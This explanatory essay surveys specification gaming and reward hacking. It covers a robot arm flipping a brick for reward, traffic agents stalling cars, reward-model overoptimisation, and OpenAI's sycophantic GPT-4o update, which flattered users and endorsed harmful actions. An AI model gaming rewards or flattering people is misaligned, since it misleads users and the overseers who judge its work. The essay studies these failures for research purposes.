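In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. This goal is easy to write as a reward of 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm moves more or less at random and practically never stacks the bricks in a 7.5-second trial, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

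They therefore added rewards for getting part of the way:

| What the arm has achieved | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The fullest version also had terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

While the team was still designing these rewards, an arm learned to flip the brick over. According to Popov and colleagues, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues write that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. Turning the brick upside down put that face on top, so the arm earned the reward without lifting the brick.

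One repair is to describe the goal more fully. Krakovna and colleagues would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. This works as long as the designer thinks of every condition, but they note that it is easy to miss one.

Popov and colleagues found a way to do without the partial rewards. They started each trial at some point along a successful attempt by an already trained controller, so the arm sometimes began with the brick in its grip or nearly in place. The arm then reached the goal often enough to learn from the reward for stacked bricks alone. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the team's trained arms stacked the bricks 95.5% of the time. This method works only when the goal is rarely reached but easy to define, so it wouldn't help with a goal like a polite tone, which is hard to define.

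In a less famous failure from the same team, an arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. With the amounts in the table, holding the brick earns 0.25 at each step. Letting go earns 1 if the brick lands properly and perhaps 0.125 if it doesn't, since the fingers are still nearby. If there is time for only one attempt, letting go earns more on average only when it succeeds more than one time in seven, and an agent early in training may well succeed less often.

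These failures differ from the boat's, because stacking earned four times as much as grasping. All the combined rewards that Popov and colleagues describe included the reward for stacking. If it was in place when the arm flipped the brick, stacking as intended would still have earned the most. In that case, the arm had only learned something easier, much as the image classifiers learned to use colour and background, and a stronger learner would have gone on to stack the bricks.

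### When an omitted good falls to its minimum

The boat is closer to the kind of failure that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) tries to explain. The paper proves that Russell's remark about extreme values must hold under certain conditions.

In their model, people value $L$ different attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ goes up whenever any attribute does. Each attribute $i$ also has a lowest possible value $b_i$. A machine then maximises a proxy that rises with every attribute it names but names fewer than $L$ of them. Both the proxy and the cost change smoothly enough to have no jumps. The theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state $s^*$, then

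$$s^*_k = b_k$$

for every attribute $k$ that the proxy omits.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and the machine could use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the final state can't have maximized it.

As an example, take 10 units to divide between $a$ and $b$, a true utility of $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, and a proxy that counts only $a$. The square roots mean that each further unit of the same good adds less than the one before. Suppose the machine starts with one unit in $a$ and moves the others over gradually:

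| $a$ | $b$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The proxy and the true utility rise together up to the even split. The next four units lower true utility by 0.47, and the last unit lowers it by 0.84 because it removes all that is left of $b$.

This result depends mostly on competition for the same resources, as with the carpenter's ten hours. If tight joints made the chair both handsome and strong, the carpenter could neglect strength without losing much of it. The theorem also requires thorough optimisation, since a machine that stopped at $a = 6$ would leave the true utility at 4.45, almost the maximum. Finally, it requires that nobody change the proxy or switch the machine off along the way.

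For the boat, the shared resource was time, since time spent in the lagoon could not be spent on the course. The theorem assumes that the machine finds the state that scores highest on its proxy, so it fits the flipped brick less well if stacking earned more than flipping.

An attribute at its minimum is also not necessarily a disaster. If the true utility were $a + 2b$ and the proxy counted only $b$, putting all 10 units into $b$ would give a true utility of 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that their first theorem leaves this open, and they add a second one about harm. It assumes *compactness*, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes things worse than whatever standard you have set. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes the true utility below any given level, if an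 omitted attribute can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too strong and too weak. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and on the starting state. Suppose most of the resources in the worked example are idle at first, with $a = 2$ and $b = 2$. The true utility is then 2.83, and maximising $a$ raises it to 3.16, so even this crude proxy improves on doing nothing.

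Neth also considers compactness too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, meaning a level that no change can push utility below, however drastic. Yet proxies can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The square roots are an example, since they never go below zero.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, maximising the proxy all the way leaves people worse off than they are now. In the worked example, it holds from any starting point with a true utility above 3.16. The condition comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove, but people can judge whether it holds without writing down their whole utility function. They only have to ask whether any amount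 of $a$ would make up for having no $b$. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. If the papers had no significance, no number of them would make up for it.

The result concerns only the long run, as Neth admits, and gives no idea of how soon the damage begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two ways to avoid this. A machine could hold all the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. Or people could keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. They measure how much an attribute matters by its *sensitivity*, which is how much the true utility rises for each extra bit of resources spent on it. With $a = 1$ and $b = 9$, the sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so the machine should aim for more $a$. The sensitivities are equal at the even split, so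 the machine should stop there.

Both remedies require people to keep track of attributes that they may have left out because they couldn't measure them. Neth makes this objection and suggests the more modest approach of stopping optimisation as soon as things seem to be getting worse. People then only need to know the direction of the change, though even this can be hard to tell when the damage appears late or has several possible causes.

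### Stronger agents, lower true rewards

The theorem does not establish how good a machine has to be before it does harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with agents of different ability. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19 in a city, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and scored the agents on both the proxy and the true reward. Their main measure of ability was the size of the neural network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

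| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt drop |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No drop |
| COVID-19 | No political cost | Abrupt drop |
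| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No drop |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Gradual drop |

In the clearest case, the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Cars on a slip road have to merge onto a motorway, and the agent, a neural network, controls some of them. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the others a little. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If it stays where it is and the others drive at 90 km/h, the average rises to about 86 km/h, although the waiting car never reaches its destination.

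Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes *phase transitions*. They matter because they are hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. Someone who extended a plot of true reward against network size would have expected a larger network to merge as well. It is less certain how sudden the drops really are, because the team had only 10 to 23 agents for each proxy when it sorted its traffic and COVID-19 agents into acceptable and problematic ones for a later experiment.

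A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not guarantee safety either. Pan and colleagues measured it over 30 runs of an agent, once early in training and once when the proxy reward peaked. The correlation was lower in the trained agents but usually still high, even where the true reward had dropped. Of the four simulations they checked, only the traffic simulation that used average speed as its proxy had a negative correlation.

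The team also varied ability in other ways, and the results were less consistent. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that neglected smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had shown no such drop. In the traffic simulation, giving agents finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and barely changed the proxy reward. More testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID-19 simulation. Because agents in these two cases gained little on the proxy, trading one reward for the other can't fully explain the loss of true reward.

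Some of the drops also depend on how the true reward is defined. The larger COVID-19 networks imposed restrictions sooner, which kept both the average level of restrictions and the use of intensive care low. They scored badly only because the true reward also penalized the political backlash from restricting people who could see no sign of an outbreak. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, which made the safer treatment more expensive, though a patient with good insurance would probably still prefer it. A similar defense is harder to make for the traffic simulation, where cars were left waiting on the slip road.

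In Riverraid, a flawed proxy did no harm. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they collected points by passing checkpoints. Survival helped both rewards, so agents gave up little of the true reward by pursuing the proxy. Even here, some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, which let them survive without shooting.

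Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. They measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. Every method they reported scored below 60% on at least one proxy.

### What a list of examples can establish

Five drops in nine is not an estimate of how often rewards go wrong, because the team designed all nine proxies to be flawed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to a rate. In its experiments, a program generated artificial environments and random pairs of rewards, $R_0$ and $R_1$. The first was the true reward, and the proxies were mixtures of the two:

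$$R_t = (1-t)R_0 + tR_1$$

A larger $t$ makes the proxy worse. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell at some point during optimisation of the proxy. But real designers don't choose their rewards at random. They pick proxies that seem related to the goal, which should make failures rarer, but they also tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure, which may make failures more common.

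People looking for evidence from real projects usually turn to a list compiled by the researcher Victoria Krakovna. She announced it in 2018 in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, drawing on several earlier collections. One was by Gwern, who wanted people to cite real cases and included his collection in his essay on the tank legend. By 2020 Krakovna's list had around 60 examples.

The list is good evidence that specification gaming occurs in very different settings. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but exploited a fault in the simulated physics, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In another example, people judged from a video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. A comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* quotes a third, in which an agent practised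 in a neural network's imitation of a game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs and even put out fireballs that were starting to form. These failures came from faults in the physics, the human judgement and the imitation, so better reward formulas alone would not have prevented them.

A list like this can't show how often specification gaming happens, however, because it leaves out the projects in which nothing went wrong. Krakovna asked for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution, which favours striking cases, and anyone could submit one. New submissions arrived after the list had received some attention, so its length partly reflects its own publicity. The flipped brick gets a single clause in Popov and colleagues' account of their design work, and their final arms stacked bricks reliably. On the other hand, people can only submit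 what they notice. A burning boat is easy to notice, but a designer who looked only at the average speed would have seen the stopped cars as an improvement.

Most of these results are several years old and come from small networks trained only on the game they played. Later research found the same pattern in chatbots trained on a model of human preferences, where performance on the true goal rises and then falls. Researchers have also documented language models exploiting flaws in their tasks after reinforcement learning. They can run the same task hundreds of times with these models and count how often the exploit occurs, which they could not do in the boat and brick examples.

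## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a chatbot trained on approval

A program can keep score in a boat-racing game, but it can't measure how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers build a score from people's opinions. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

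### How opinions become a reward

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A reward model, usually another language model that outputs a single number, learns to predict these choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers into the probability that a person prefers A:

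$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the choices people made. A reward model is therefore a kind of classifier, and it can learn shortcuts, as image classifiers do. If the answers people chose in its training data are usually longer, it may learn to reward length.

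Next comes reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy with the highest total then gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

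A small $\lambda$ can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but more candid one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.36. A chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the agreeable one 59% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, but 97% with $\lambda = 0.1$.

OpenAI trains its models with a combination of reward signals. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the final behaviour.

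### The release and the withdrawal

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. The feedback change was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with urgent topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested they liked it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems.

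The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just started using the same kind of ratings as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on them.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that the model felt slightly off, but the test results were good, and OpenAI released it because the users in the test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

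The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as expected. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

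OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees gave a somewhat different account in a New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They said that users preferred a version called HH and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language, and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the article, states that managers approved the release to prioritise engagement. In both accounts, the testers had doubts and the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

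The problem predated this update. The Star's reprint (2025) of the same article reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders were already getting emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder adds that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

### What OpenAI established and what it conjectured

OpenAI could establish the dates, the test results, the added reward and the reasons for the release from its own records, though outsiders have mostly had to rely on its account. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general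 effect.

The suggestion that harmless changes can combine badly is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while a signal based on user approval scores them 0.2 and 0.9. The flattering answer has the higher weighted average once approval has more than 30% of the weight. If three changes each shift 12% of the weight to approval, any one alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.77 to 0.71. Candour then resembles an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because giving it up raises the model's score.

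Testing this explanation would require retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes. OpenAI reported no such experiment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, but also described user ratings as a normal part of training. If OpenAI was already using ratings, the new element was how they entered the reward, and their weight may have mattered more than their presence.

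### Gold reward rises, then falls

The general danger of optimizing too hard against a reward model was well known by then. It had been hard to measure because each measurement would need many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by having a program make the judgements instead.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The study used these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold model's scores then showed whether the answers had really improved.

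They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To describe the curves, they measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. The *KL divergence* does this by averaging, over the optimised model's answers, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores closely followed

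$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how much optimisation raises the gold score, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimisation erodes that gain. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

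Made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ show the shape for best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. Choosing from 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing from 147, although the chosen answer's proxy score is higher.

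A formula chosen to fit existing points may fail on new ones, so Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on larger samples. They had chosen it using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

They connect the two terms to the kinds of Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The regressional effect, which comes from random errors in the proxy, affects $\alpha$. They attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to the extremal effect, because optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but not once they run to several pages.

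Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score.

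### What later work confirms and revises

Later studies found the same rise and fall under other conditions. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same setup of gold and proxy models and found that combining several reward models reduces the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* examined methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, these methods deteriorate similarly when they change the chatbot too much. Lambert, in lecture slides on training from human feedback, says the pattern recurs in practice, with the training reward climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

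Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the gold score first grows roughly in proportion to $d$. If the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ above the mean. For large $n$, the KL divergence is close to $\ln n$, so quality grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which is $d$.

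They also answer a question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the benefit depends on the amount of preference data. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the average gain $\Delta$ can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the original model stops helping once $K$ exceeds the logarithm on the right. The limit rises very slowly with more data. The bound accounts for the rise and for a ceiling, but not for the fall.

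Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% over this range. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from an existing model, so the result still needs testing in full reinforcement learning on human preferences.

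The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so these experiments can only show a gap between the proxy and those preferences. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between what people choose and what they actually want, which their setup can't capture. If the GPT-4o update had merely exploited errors in predicting users' approval, the users in the A/B test should have disliked it. They liked it, which suggests that the second gap was important. The first may still have contributed, since the reaction was much worse after the full release.

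### Whether people's preferences teach models to agree

OpenAI's conjecture depends on people rewarding agreement, and the evidence that they do is weaker than one might expect. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

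Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object to counting all agreement as sycophancy, since a chatbot should agree with someone who is right. They used a language model to judge how much the answers in three datasets of human preferences agreed with the user, and whether that agreement was warranted. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries. The difference was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

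The collections differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In these cases, Chatbot Arena's raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. What a reward model learns about agreement therefore depends on whom developers ask and how they ask.

A weak preference can have a strong effect. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time. In the earlier example, strong optimisation turned a 59% preference into 97%, though that calculation is only an illustration because real pairs also differ in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a second route, in which a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn the shortcut of agreeing in general.

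In another of their experiments, a language model supplied the rewards, following written grading rules for values such as supportiveness. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the rules from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but some rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The researchers trained a small Llama model twice for each value, once with rules that emphasised it and once with rules that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the rules emphasised the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The difference appeared for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

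Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy mostly arises before models are trained on preferences. They tested three openly documented models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

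This is good evidence that human preferences are not the only cause. It is less informative about GPT-4o, because curated comparisons for small models may differ a lot from ratings by ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI's updates also involve new example answers, so the newer data in the April update could have contributed to the change.

### Sycophancy across current models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as forging a signature. Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

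The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the comparison rate for the Reddit posts is zero. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice answers counted, so the rates are a poor measure of how often a chatbot avoids taking sides.

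Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. This fits OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the users were synthetic and real stored memories are often less complete.

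Combining such figures into a single ranking would be a mistake. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers define sycophancy differently and rarely ask people whether an answer seems sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the rate at which one model abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 66% to 43% during training, while the rate at which it echoed the user's opinions rose from 71% to 92%.

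### Whether flattery counts as gaming

If the goal was to give people answers they liked at the time, the GPT-4o update achieved it, at least in the A/B test. On this view, the update wasn't a case of specification gaming, and OpenAI learned that it had wanted the wrong thing. One could also argue that adults are entitled to prefer a warm answer to a critical one, and that a company shouldn't overrule them.

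OpenAI's Model Spec, however, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company's testers were supposed to judge the model by it. By that standard, the update fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, because it satisfied the reward without achieving the intended outcome. The decision to release it makes the company's actual goal less clear. If managers mainly wanted people to return every day, flattery served that goal. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to gain from this kind of engagement while users bear most of the risk.

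The case for making considered benefit the goal rests on evidence that people can approve of answers that are against their own interests. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read a sycophantic or a more critical answer. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version felt 25% to 62% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the answers that had this effect.

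Whether the effect is harmful depends partly on who was right. In the imagined conflicts, the researchers relied on the majority's verdict. In the real ones, they heard only one side, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation and did not track what happened to their relationships.

Developers can respect users' choices without relying on their first reaction by asking them again later. After the withdrawal, OpenAI announced that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should catch advice that people come to regret, but it may miss a person who was wrongly told they were right, lost a friend over it and still believes the friend was to blame. OpenAI also promised to let testers' concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good. That could catch such cases, but it means a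 few employees decide what is good for hundreds of millions of users.

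## Language models that lose calibration and variety in post-training

A language model that has only learned to predict text, known as a *base model*, has two useful properties that a later reward may not encourage. Its probabilities are a fair guide to how often it is right, and it can answer the same question in many different ways. Post-training often weakens both. This can happen even when training rewards only correct answers, whereas the problem with the GPT-4o update could be blamed on users approving of the wrong answers.

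### Why predicting text makes a model calibrated

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right.

Cross-entropy favours calibration. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is $-0.6 \ln 0.8 - 0.4 \ln 0.2$, or 0.78 nats. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.67 nats, and no other probability would give a lower loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalises this argument. If scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment should therefore end up roughly calibrated.

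A calibrated model can still make false statements. If the training data doesn't contain a person's birthday, the calibrated probability for each date is about 1 in 365, so a base model completing the sentence "She was born on" will pick a date more or less at random and almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts like birthdays is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of facts seen once is a good estimate of how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

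The low probability is still useful because it shows that the model is guessing. A program could read it and warn the user, and a model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever its best answer has a low probability.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI published two charts with GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts compare the model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and clearly less well afterwards.

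A reward for correct answers can have this effect by itself. Suppose there are many questions that the model can't tell apart, and A is right in 60% of them and B in 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. Now let every right answer earn a reward of 1. If the model answers A with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the model towards always answering A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the original model only reduces the effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula for the optimised chatbot gives A a probability of 92%.

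The evidence from smaller models mostly fits this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated even with a billion parameters or fewer. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, it found that the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version also trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two versions learned from cross-entropy, which is lowest when probabilities match real frequencies, while DPO's loss lacks this property. One model family is a small sample, but *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration among the methods it compared.

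Step-by-step reasoning can also break a model's calibration, without any change to its parameters. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that a base model is calibrated about the meaning of an answer only if it can predict that meaning before it starts to write. If the model reasons step by step first, the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet, so it may not be able to predict the meaning in advance.

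At least some of the damage is easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of a small pre-trained model, Gemma-3-12B, to correct that of GPT-4o. The average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. This helps anyone who needs reliable probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o itself had kept the information needed for calibration, because some of that information came from another model. Training a new last layer for an image classifier is a cleaner test, since the layer can use only what the network already computes.

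### Grading that rewards guessing

Most users care less about a model's probabilities than about whether it answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing in these cases because the usual way of grading them makes guessing the best strategy. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

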